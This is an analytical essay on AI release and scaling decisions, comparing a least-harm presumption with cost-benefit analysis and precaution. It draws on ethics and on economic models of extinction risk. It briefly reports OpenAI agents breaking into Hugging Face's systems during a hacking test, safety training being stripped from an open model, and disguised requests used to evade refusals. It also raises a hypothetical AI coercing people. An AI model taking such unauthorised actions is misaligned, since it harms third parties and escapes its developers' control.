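# Presumptions favouring less harmful options in AI release and scaling decisions

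## The decisions and the three rules

The least-harm presumption is a rule for choosing between actions that may hurt people. It favours the least harmful option unless the benefits of another clearly outweigh its added harm. In artificial intelligence, it applies to two kinds of decision made by the companies building the most capable models. Release decisions determine who may use a finished model and on what terms, while scaling decisions determine whether to start, continue, slow or stop training a more capable one. The presumption is an alternative to two better-known rules, cost-benefit analysis and the precautionary principle.

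### Five ways to release a model

Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of systems announced between 2018 and 2022, places release options on a scale instead of dividing them into open and closed, as arguments about release often do. The scale runs from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems that anyone can download in full. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common danger limits across companies, uses five steps: internal use, trusted access, filtered public access, ordinary public access and open weights. The steps differ in exposure, meaning how much of the harm a model makes possible is within reach of people who would cause it. Exposure depends on how many such people get access, how much of the model's ability the safeguards leave them, how fast they can run it, how often their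 misuse goes undetected, and how much leaks through theft or insiders.

Under internal use, only the developer's own staff and software work with the model. The developer runs every copy, can log what the model does and can switch it off. An employee may still misuse the model, or an intruder may steal it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that companies often use their most advanced systems in-house first, yet the public knows far less about how they decide on that than about how they decide on external release.

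Trusted access opens the model to outsiders whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, for example, lets approved users do defensive cybersecurity work with fewer refusals from its models. OpenAI reviews each application, weighing who the applicant is, what they intend and what could go wrong, and a subscription does not guarantee approval. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. Some safeguards still apply to them. Under trusted access, a developer knows its users and can withdraw their access, but it cannot keep out everyone dangerous. Anterola and colleagues expect some skilled attackers, and far fewer unskilled ones, to get through by using front companies, hijacked accounts or insiders.

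With filtered public access, anyone can sign up, but safeguards block the most dangerous requests. OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra roughly this way in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. It was also the first to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests that testers had disguised to get past its training, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers of protection had to catch the rest. OpenAI warned that these layers would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

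A developer can use two release options for the same model at once. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra first to vetted organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers and outside programmers access within days. OpenAI limited the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

Ordinary public access lacks the extra filters, but the difference is one of degree because a hosted model usually has some safeguards. Customers typically reach the model through an API, a connection that sends their requests to the developer's computers and returns the answers. Because the model stays on those computers, the developer keeps a good deal of control. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) write that the developer can monitor use, limit its rate, detect odd patterns,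 revoke accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Discontinuing the model stops further use but does not remove attack code or forged documents that users have already saved.

A developer that chooses open weights publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then download, copy and alter them, and the developer has none of the powers that Toh and Jain list over the downloaded copies. Removing safeguards is cheap. Toh and Jain cite a team that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model. Licence terms against misuse are hard to enforce, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Weights can also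 become public without the developer choosing to release them. In 2022 the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after Stability AI began offering hosted access, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

Open weights also bring benefits that hosted access cannot fully match. Toh and Jain, who oppose open weights for the most capable models, list private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research, independent auditing and less dependence on a few firms. The option with the most exposure is therefore not necessarily the worst, and a developer needs some way to weigh these benefits against the exposure.

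### Decisions about training

Scaling decisions come earlier, and harm can occur before the company gives outsiders access to the model. An intruder may steal the model during development. The model may also do damage itself, because developers now train and test models as agents, programs that take actions on computers as well as answering questions. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability that involved no customers.

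OpenAI therefore distinguishes malicious people using a model from the model taking unauthorised actions, and treats unauthorised actions as a danger during internal development as well as after release. After the break-in, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It held certain larger runs back for longer and restarted the largest on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. Anthropic, a rival developer, has assessed the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its *Risk Report* (2026) judges external use a less likely source of catastrophe than internal use when the company already knows of the misalignment or when it shows only in some contexts. A rule that governed only release would not address the risk from internal use.

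The options also differ, since a release decision determines which users get access, while a scaling decision sets the pace of training and the conditions under which it may continue. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, as Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported. The company kept smaller experiments going and said it might extend the delay if its progress by January fell short. It was also trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained model could help to improve AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a reason for such intermediate options in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: the size of AI's risks depends heavily on what its builders do, so they have to ask how to build it as well as whether to. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, describes safeguards for successive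 stages of a model's life. These are sealed-off environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and added protection against large-scale misuse once the public has access.

### Harm, risk and the burden of proof

Suppose a doctor must choose between two painkillers for a patient. Drug A causes two days of nausea in one patient in ten. Drug B does the same, and also gives one patient in a hundred an ulcer that causes 60 days of illness. Nausea and ulcers are harms, meaning setbacks to a person's health, property or other interests.

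Risk here means how severe a harm is combined with how likely it is. Ziosi and colleagues contrast ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people, with ISO 31000, a general management standard that defines it as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including welcome effects. The safety definition is the useful one here because the broader one would count some benefits as part of the risk, so nobody could weigh the two against each other.

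An option's expected harm is the sum of its possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. Drug A's expected harm is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 days of illness per patient, and Drug B's is 0.2 + 0.01 × 60 = 0.8 days. Anterola and colleagues apply the same method to AI-assisted crime. For each type of attack, they write E[H] = N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success.

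A baseline is the situation with which one compares an option. Drug B adds 0.6 days of illness compared with drug A, but only 0.1 compared with an older drug that the patient already takes, which has an expected harm of 0.7 days. A model's marginal risk is the harm left after subtracting the baseline harm. Anterola and colleagues subtract the harm that criminals would do without AI, whereas a developer might prefer to subtract the harm that rival models already make possible, which can give a very different result.

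Suppose the studies disagree about drug B's risk of ulcers. The burden of proof determines who must produce the evidence, and who loses if it is inconclusive. The patient gets drug A if the burden lies with those who want to prescribe drug B, and drug B if it lies with those who object. A presumption is a default conclusion, such as the innocence of the accused in a criminal court, that stands until someone gives strong enough reasons against it.

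### The three rules

Under the least-harm presumption, a decision-maker chooses the least harmful available option unless another option's benefits clearly outweigh its added harm. Under cost-benefit analysis, the decision-maker favours no option in advance and chooses the one with the largest expected benefits minus expected harms. Under the precautionary principle, which is a family of rules, the decision-maker takes protective action against serious harm before scientists have established the harm.

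The doctor's choice shows how the three rules can give different answers. Suppose drug B spares the patient one more day of pain than drug A does, and a day of pain counts the same as a day of illness. The added benefit is 1 day and the added harm is 0.6 days, so cost-benefit analysis favours drug B. A doctor who follows the presumption has to decide what "clearly" means. If the added benefit must be at least twice the added harm, it would have to be at least 1.2 days, so the patient gets drug A. Precaution adds little as long as the ulcers are well understood. It would matter if a few early reports linked drug B to liver failure and nobody yet knew whether the link was real.

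In easy cases all three rules agree. They all allow a developer to release the weights of a small speech transcription model that has wide uses and offers almost nothing to a criminal. They also all forbid any release of a model that would reliably guide amateurs through making a dangerous virus and has no working safeguards. Most of the decisions developers argue over fall between these two cases.

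The choice of baseline matters a great deal there, because a model that looks harmful compared with a world without AI may look nearly harmless compared with the models already on sale. The margin k also matters. It is how many times larger the added benefit must be than the added harm to override the presumption (2 in the doctor's case). A third dispute is about diffuse harm, meaning small losses or small risks to very many people. Even if some exchange rate makes the totals equal, it is far from obvious that a few wasted minutes for each of a hundred million people should count as much as a few deaths.

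The rules also differ in how they handle uncertainty, since calculating expected harm requires probabilities and sometimes nobody has good ones. Anterola and colleagues could give illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but they found the evidence on biological misuse too thin to support a numerical limit. Competition matters too, because a developer that holds a model back prevents less harm if a competitor releases a similar one a month later. Anterola and colleagues quote a passage in which Anthropic calls safety a collective action problem for this reason.

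### Has anyone adopted the presumption?

No developer or legislature appears to have adopted the least-harm presumption in this exact form. The leading companies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted such thresholds in nine of twelve published safety policies in 2025, and conditions for halting development in eight. Anterola and colleagues cite that count and set out the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI use for cyber, biological and AI-research risks. Those thresholds mark a point on a scale of ability or harm, but none requires a company to compare its release options and pick the least harmful. A company could therefore comply with its policy and still choose a riskier form of release that offered only a trivial extra benefit.

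OpenAI also applied a test of sufficiency when it released Astra, judging that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". That test may not last, since OpenAI was already revising the underlying policy, its Preparedness Framework, in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company lists harm minimization among the five values of its Model Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported in October. But the Model Spec concerns how models should behave towards users, and the company may still be wrong to release a model that minimizes harm in its answers.

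The law is no closer to requiring such a presumption. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks, defined as risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. According to Anterola and colleagues, SB 53 penalises a developer only for failing to follow its own framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin, but this differs from the margin k. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, the European margin allows for errors in the risk assessment, safeguards that fail and abilities that grow after testing, whereas k compares benefits with harms. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard in 2025 for when a developer should publish a model's weights.

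The presumption's parts are familiar from ethics, safety law and company policy. Ethics supplies the harm-benefit asymmetry, the view that reasons against causing a harm are stronger than reasons for conferring a benefit of the same size. The comparison between options comes from safety law and related standards, which often require manufacturers in safety-critical industries to show, before release, that they cannot reasonably reduce the risk any further. Company policy has begun to supply a burden of proof. In September 2026, OpenAI took the position in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a developer should need structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. That places the burden on whoever wants to continue the run. The amount of evidence needed to meet it remained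 unsettled, since OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on the framework to codify them.

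## The case for a presumption favouring the less harmful option

The presumption works as a procedure. A developer lists the feasible ways of releasing a model, estimates the expected harm and benefit of each against the same baseline and on the same scale, and ranks them by expected harm. The least harmful option becomes its provisional choice. The developer then goes through the others in order of increasing harm, and replaces its provisional choice x with a more harmful option y only if

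B(y) − B(x) > k × [H(y) − H(x)]

Here B is expected benefit, H is expected harm and k is the margin. The developer's decision is the option it holds at the end of the list.

It has to go through the whole list. Suppose the doctor choosing a painkiller uses a margin of 2, and the pharmacy stocks drugs C and D as well as A and B. As before, a day of pain counts the same as a day of illness.

| Drug | Expected days of illness | Days of pain spared, beyond drug A | Comparison | Provisional choice |
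|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | Starting point | A |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | Gains 1 day over A; needs more than 1.2 | A |
| C | 1.0 | 2 | Gains 2 days over A; needs more than 1.6 | C |
| D | 1.3 | 2.5 | Gains 0.5 days over C; needs more than 0.6 | C |

A doctor who stopped when drug B failed would never have reached drug C. Drug D would pass if the doctor compared it only with drug A, because it gains 2.5 days and needs more than 2.2. But drug C gives the patient most of that relief with less illness. (For a fixed k, the procedure picks the same option as a cost-benefit analysis that counts every unit of harm k times.)

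The rule combines a duty to look for alternatives, a margin and a burden of proof, and a developer could accept any one of these without the others. The duty to look for alternatives matters even if the margin k is 1, because a company that considers only internal use and open weights may find that open weights pass easily, when trusted access would have given most of the benefit for much less harm. The burden of proof matters when the evidence is inconclusive. If one team thinks the added benefit is five times the added harm and another thinks the two are equal, a margin of 3 does not settle what to do, so the less harmful option stands because the case against it has not been proved.

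### Why harming might count for more than helping

The margin needs a moral defence more than the other two parts do, because it can lead a developer to reject an option that would do more good than harm. One defence comes from W. D. Ross, a British philosopher who thought that people have several basic duties, any of which can give way to a weightier one. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, separated the duty not to injure others from the duty to do them good, and called the first "of a more stringent character". He wrote that we would not in general think it right to kill one person to keep another alive, or to steal from one person to give alms to another. Both acts seem wrong even if the gain equals the loss.

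Ross's work supports having a margin more than it supports putting a number on it. He thought that no principle leads from a set of competing duties to a verdict on a particular act, and he compared such verdicts to judging the beauty of a poem. He also admitted that he could not prove his basic duties to a reader who did not recognise them, and could only ask that reader to think again.

Later philosophers made the idea more precise. Deontologists hold that the rightness of an act does not depend mainly on how much good it produces. On strict versions, some acts are wrong whatever the consequences, so nobody may kill one innocent person even to save a million. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) describes a popular moderate version built on the harm-benefit asymmetry, in which the extra weight of harms is large but not infinite. Killing one person to save one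 is unacceptable, but killing one to save a million may be acceptable. A strict deontologist sets the margin k at infinity for certain acts, an ordinary cost-benefit analyst sets it at 1, and a moderate deontologist sets it somewhere in between.

The harm-benefit asymmetry cannot justify the presumption by itself, because many of the hoped-for benefits of AI come from preventing harm. A model that speeds up drug research, for example, spares people disease. If that counts as preventing harm, a developer is weighing harm against harm, and the asymmetry gives no reason to treat the two sides differently. A defender of the presumption therefore also needs the distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

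Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, illustrates the distinction between doing and allowing harm with two rescues. In the first, a rescuer can save Alistair and Bryan only by not stopping to help Charlie, who will die. In the second, the rescuer can save them only by pushing a boulder towards Charlie, which will kill him. Each rescue saves two people and leaves one dead, yet most people think the rescuer may leave Charlie behind but may not push the boulder. According to the doctrine, this is because doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it.

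### Necessity and proportionality

The most detailed accounts of how to compare options come from writers on self-defence and war. These writers usually require defensive force to be proportionate, meaning that the harm it does is not excessive relative to the harm it prevents, and necessary, meaning roughly that no less harmful means would work. The presumption's duty to look for alternatives comes from the necessity requirement.

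The simplest necessity rule allows a defender to inflict only the least harm that can stop the attack. Someone who can save himself by breaking an attacker's leg may not kill her. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, shows that this rule fails when the options differ in their chances of success. Suppose that disarming the attacker would break her rib and has a 0.5 chance of working, while shooting her dead has a 0.9 chance. The rule requires the defender to try disarming her, and would still require it if the chance were 0.1. A rule that lets the defender take the most effective proportionate option also fails. It would let him kill her instead of breaking her rib even if disarming had a 0.85 chance of working, when killing her would raise his chance of success by only 0.05.

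Lazar's solution is to compare the options in pairs and ask whether the extra protection justifies the extra harm. In one of his examples, a defender can inflict 10 units of harm and avert 10, or inflict 15 and avert 14. The more forceful option inflicts five more units to avert four more, so it is unnecessary. This is very close to the presumption's test. The main difference is that Lazar weights the harms before comparing them, so that an injury to a bystander counts for more than the same injury to the attacker. After that, the extra protection only has to match the extra harm. A developer could likewise give more weight to harms to outsiders than to harms that users knowingly risk, which a single value of k cannot do.

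Lazar judges necessity by the evidence available to a reasonable person in the defender's position. If a hidden button under the desk would have raised a barrier, shooting still counts as necessary when the defender could not have known about the button. A developer could likewise defend itself by saying that nobody could have foreseen a safer option, though it could not easily say this about an option it never looked into. But Lazar leaves open what counts as available evidence and who should pay for tests that nobody has yet run. The ethics of defence therefore supports the search for alternatives much more strongly than it supports the burden of proof.

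A safer option is rarely just as good in other respects, so identifying one does not settle the argument. Hurka (2008), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, notes that the condition that war be a last resort would be easy to apply if some alternative achieved all the same goods. Diplomacy often achieves fewer of them, or achieves them less fully, and it can carry its own risks. Trusted access is similarly an imperfect substitute for open weights, because it prevents some crimes but does not let people run a model privately or adapt it as they like.

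McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, gives two cases in which soldiers try to save 100 civilians. In the first, one plan is certain to save them all but kills a bystander, while the other kills nobody and has an 80% chance of success. McMahan does not count the bystander's death as unnecessary, because the plan that causes it is significantly more likely to work. In the second, one plan is certain to succeed but kills two bystanders, while the other has a 99% chance of success and kills ten of the attackers instead. He prefers the plan that spares the bystanders. In expectation, the plan that kills bystanders saves 20 more civilians for one bystander's death in the first case, and one more for two deaths in the second. These judgements support comparing the extra benefit with the extra harm, but they are consistent with requiring almost any margin below 20.

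A comparative rule also helps when every option is bad. Lazar imagines a defender whose foot is on a pressure pad as an attacker is about to break his wrist. If he keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, another dart will put her in hospital for a year. Neither harm is proportionate to a broken wrist, but he plainly ought to lift his foot. D'Alessandro finds a related gap in rules that prohibit any act whose chance of serious harm is above a fixed limit. If such a rule prohibits both causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction, it doesn't help someone who must choose between them. A developer that relied only on capability thresholds could face the same problem, for instance if thieves stole a dangerous model and every response carried serious risks.

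### Lesser evils, with and without risk

Unlike most attackers in self-defence cases, people hurt by the misuse of an AI model have usually done nothing to make themselves liable to harm. McMahan holds that harming people who are not liable needs a lesser-evil justification, meaning the harm must be necessary to prevent substantially greater harm to others.

The best-known example is the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, accept the common view that the bystander may divert it. Killing one person is normally wrong, but here it prevents something much worse. They think diverting the trolley towards two people to save five is probably wrong. The two judgements would put the minimum ratio of lives saved to people killed somewhere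 between 2.5 and 5. However, Lazar and Graham say that they chose a ratio deontologists typically accept, and that they disagree with each other about how much weight the distinction between doing and allowing has here.

Lazar and Graham also argue that the bystander is usually permitted, but not required, to divert the trolley. It is harder to show that someone must do something than that she may, because one has to show that every alternative is wrong. A duty to harm an innocent person for the good of others would also treat that person as more available for their use than a permission would. If they are right, a developer may choose an option that clears the margin, but could often stay with the less harmful option without doing wrong. The procedure at the start of this section is stricter because it requires the developer to switch. A defender of the presumption has to choose between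 these versions, and the permissive one is closer to Lazar and Graham's view.

Lazar and Graham's rule for risky choices, COST+, first ranks acts by the moral reasons for and against them, weighted by probability. A person may then choose an act that is not the best if each better act meets at least one of three conditions: it would cost the person too much, it is better only because it benefits the person, or it would impose unreasonable expected costs on others. The third condition allows a developer to keep a model internal even when a wider release would be better overall. The first gives a developer only weak grounds for releasing a model to avoid losing revenue, because Lazar and Graham think a person must bear more cost to avoid harming people than to help them.

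Causing harm can be justified as the lesser evil even when the outcome is uncertain. Lazar and Graham describe a bystander who cannot tell which of two levers does what. In a simpler version with one lever, five people will die unless the bystander pulls it. Pulling it saves all five but kills one person with probability p and two people with probability 1 − p, so the expected number killed is 2 − p. With an illustrative margin of 4, the number saved must be more than four times the expected number killed. The bystander may therefore pull the lever only if 5 > 4 × (2 − p), which means p must be above 0.75.

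Now suppose that 20 people are in danger. With probability p, the lever saves all 20 and kills one; otherwise it saves only five and kills two. The expected number saved is 5 + 15p, and with the same margin the bystander may pull the lever if p is above about 0.158. Lazar and Graham do not say what p should be, but they think the chance of saving 20 justifies a greater risk of the bad outcome than the chance of saving five. A margin applied to expected harm gives that result. Under such a margin, a developer also cannot reject an option merely because something unacceptable might happen.

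### From AI systems to their developers

D'Alessandro states the asymmetry in its most demanding form, which holds that harmful acts are impermissible unless their benefits are "dramatically greater" than their harms. He is discussing moral rules that engineers might build into an AI system to govern its conduct, and he thinks this one could be dangerous. His main example is an argument that the rule makes having children wrong, because creating a person causes that person both pain and pleasure, and in a typical life the pleasure is not dramatically greater. A powerful system that accepted this argument might try to stop people from having children, by persuasion or by force. According to a related argument, from paralysis, the rule would also forbid most everyday acts because of their remote effects.

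D'Alessandro does not apply the rule to developers, and some of his worry does not carry over to them. He fears an AI system that would follow a principle to disaster where common sense, doubt or social pressure would stop most people. A company's managers are open to those influences, and the rule would govern only their choices about a model. But a very large k would still push them towards doing as little as possible, however much good they gave up.

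D'Alessandro considers a margin of 2, which gives a harm only twice the weight of an equal benefit. He objects that the closer the two weights are to equal, the more the view looks like a search for the best outcome and the less like deontology. A developer can accept that, since it needs a workable rule and has no reason to mind mixing two moral theories. D'Alessandro also objects that nobody has a principled way to set the weight, which is as serious a problem for a developer as for a philosopher.

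The strongest reason to take the step is that the people harmed may not have consented. D'Alessandro reports that most theories based on rights or a social contract prohibit imposing serious harm on people without their consent. A patient whose operation is cancelled because criminals used a model to attack the hospital never accepted the developer's terms of use. Yet the same model may have helped to diagnose that patient. McMahan suggests that the benefits must be substantially greater than the harms only when the victims and beneficiaries are different people, and that benefits of equal size may be enough when they are the same people.

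Which description fits depends partly on whether one looks before or after a release. Beforehand, nobody can name the victims, and most people face a small added risk and can expect some benefit. Afterwards, particular people have lost far more than they gained. D'Alessandro endorses a principle from the philosopher Charlotte Unruh that favours assessing risks in advance. It holds that if an act does not raise anyone's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it.

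Suppose a model useful to both hackers and defenders cuts everyone's yearly chance of a serious loss from 5 to 4 in 10,000. Some people will suffer attacks that would not have happened without the model, but on Unruh's principle those attacks give the developer no reason to apply a margin. Now suppose the chance falls to 3 in 10,000 for customers of well-protected banks and rises to 7 in 10,000 for patients of hospitals with old software. The hospital patients have a claim to the extra protection of a margin even if the average has fallen, and a developer that looks only at the average would miss it. A margin is therefore easier to justify when harms fall on people who get little from the release than when they are spread across people who gain from it.

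The step also assumes that the developer does harm, when often a criminal uses the model to hurt people. Lazar and Graham say that deontologists typically put their own duties ahead of making sure that others do theirs. A critic could conclude that the developer merely fails to prevent someone else's wrong and needs no special margin for that. This seems too lenient when the developer has supplied the tool and could foresee the misuse. The critic's argument is even weaker when the model acts without anyone's authorisation, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because no criminal comes between the developer's decision and the harm. The argument is stronger when the model gives a criminal information he could easily have found elsewhere.

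### The people a withheld model would have helped

Withholding a model can hurt people too. If releasing a model would make a treatment available a year earlier, some patients will die in that year because the developer kept the model internal. A critic can fairly ask why a rule against harm should overlook those patients.

Defenders reply that the presumption does count the deaths a release would prevent. They are part of the release's expected benefit and can outweigh its harms. But defenders do not multiply those deaths by k, because a developer that withholds a model allows a disease to take its course, while one that releases the model helps to bring about the harms that follow. The critic might answer that a release also does good, and that doing good deserves extra weight too. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, cite the philosophers Andreas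 Mogensen and William MacAskill, who deny this and argue that doing good lacks the special significance of doing harm.

A more radical critic rejects the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an example by the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. If letting someone die were always as bad as killing, a developer would have to count deaths from delay the same as deaths from misuse, and the case for a margin between them would fail. But Jones wants the boy dead and has no good reason to leave him there, while a developer may hold back a model to protect other people. The example does not show that the distinction doesn't matter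 in that case.

The distinction between doing and allowing harm is harder to apply once people depend on a model. McMahan argues in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) that withdrawing aid counts as killing if the aid was already complete and self-sustaining, and as letting die if it still needed further contributions from the person giving it. A hosted model needs the developer to keep running it, so ending access would normally count as allowing harm, even to a clinic that relies on it. But Ross thought that keeping a promise normally comes before doing good, so a developer that had guaranteed the clinic five years of access would need a stronger reason to end it than to refuse a new customer.

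Even if the distinction holds, the presumption can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose that a wider release would prevent 30 deaths and cause 10. With a margin of 4, it would have to prevent more than 40, so the developer keeps the model internal and 20 more people die than if it had released the model. Anyone who defends that margin has to accept those additional deaths in order to avoid helping to kill the ten.

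## The case for weighing costs and benefits without a presumption

Suppose the release that would prevent 30 deaths and cause 10 affects a town of 100,000 people, all equally exposed. It lowers each person's risk of dying from disease by 3 in 10,000 and raises their risk of dying in an AI-assisted attack by 1 in 10,000, so anyone in the town who wants to stay alive would choose it. A developer with a margin of 4 would refuse the release because it prevents only three deaths for each one it causes. The developer would have trouble justifying this to the townspeople, since the refusal leaves each of them more likely to die.

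Supporters of cost-benefit analysis think it is a mistake to require benefits to outweigh harms by any ratio above 1. If a harm prevented and a benefit of equal value go to the same people, they have no reason to count one for more than the other. A developer that gives the harm more weight will sometimes turn down an option that would leave those people better off.

Defenders of the presumption can accept the example of the town, because Unruh's principle gives the developer no reason for a margin when nobody's prior risk rises. Releases that help some people and harm others are harder for the cost-benefit analyst to justify. One answer is that developers make many decisions, so if different people lose each time, always choosing the largest net benefit should leave most people better off overall. That doesn't help people who lose repeatedly, as hospital patients might if attackers kept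 targeting hospitals with old software.

Delay could also lead to many deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. If a model could prevent one in a thousand of those deaths, about 62,000 more people would die during a year's delay. But it is not clear how many deaths a delay would cause. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of general human ability would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients.

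### Putting gains and losses on one scale

An analyst calculates an option's expected net benefit by subtracting the harms from the benefits in each possible outcome, then taking the probability-weighted average, as for expected harm. Anthropic's scaling policy has the related aim that benefits should exceed costs.

Subtracting costs from benefits requires a common unit, and analysts usually choose money. They value lives by what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. It does not mean that anyone would sell a particular person's life for $10 million. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones takes about $10 million as typical for a 40-year-old American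 with 40 years left to live. That makes a year of life worth around $250,000, or six times annual consumption per person.

Most releases have losers as well as winners. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed what became the compensation test. A change passes the test if the winners could repay the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they do repay them. Suppose a release is worth $50 a year to each of 10 million customers, and allows fraudsters to take $100,000 from each of 2,000 people. The customers gain $500 million and the victims lose $200 million, so the release passes.

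One objection is that the victims may never receive any of that money. The test also measures gains by what people would pay, and rich people can pay more than poor people for the same relief. Analysts can respond by giving extra weight to losses that fall on people who can least afford them. If the fraud victims are poor and their losses are given triple weight, the release fails the test because its weighted losses of $600 million exceed its gains of $500 million. In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats money as a stand-in for welfare but accepts that the two can diverge.

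Catastrophes cause a different problem, because expected losses can grow without limit if terrible outcomes are not rare enough, as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). For example, suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing 10 units, a 1 in 100 chance of losing 100, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000, and so on forever. Each possibility adds one unit of expected harm, so the total has no limit. An analyst can cap the worst loss, but the answer may then depend mostly on the cap, and there is little evidence about where to set it.

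Richard Posner, an American judge, suggested in *Catastrophe* (2004) that analysts who don't know the probability of a disaster can calculate how high it would have to be to justify a safeguard. If a safeguard costs $1 billion and would remove the whole risk of a $100 trillion disaster, it is worth buying when the probability is above 1 in 100,000. People can sometimes tell that a risk is well above or below such a figure even if they can't estimate it, but this doesn't help much when the plausible estimates fall on both sides. Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts special caution about catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a sensible reply to Weitzman, but in making it he concedes that expected net benefit should not settle every decision.

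### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster economic growth. In his first model, a planner chooses T, the number of years to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption grows at rate g, and each year carries a risk δ that the AI kills everyone. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The planner maximises this chance multiplied by the utility, or well-being, that people get from their consumption. Death has a utility of zero.

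Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

g > δ × v(c)

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, which is 6 in the United States today. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings an expected loss worth 6% of consumption, so the planner starts the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so v rises, and the planner stops the AI when v reaches 10.

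How long the planner runs the AI depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years. This makes people 55 times richer but carries a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

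The large drop between γ = 1 and γ = 2 occurs because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. If today's consumption is set at 1 and γ is 2, utility under Jones's figures is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. Life today is then worth 6, and life with unlimited consumption is worth 7. A planner who could gain at most 1 unit and lose 6 will not accept much risk.

In Jones's second model, society faces the whole risk at once when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The planner adopts AI only if the risk of extinction is below a cutoff:

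| Curvature γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings unlimited consumption | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1% cutoff can be checked by hand. Unlimited wealth would justify a risk of up to 1 in 7 if consumption would otherwise stay at today's level. But with the discount and death rates that Jones uses, ordinary growth would deliver half of the gain anyway, so the cutoff halves to 1 in 14.

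Longer lives affect the cutoff much more than greater wealth does when γ is 2 or 3. As Jones explains, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so the declining value of extra money doesn't shrink the benefit. If AI brings unlimited consumption but no medical gains, giving more weight to the future moves the cutoff towards zero, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future can instead raise the cutoff above 90%.

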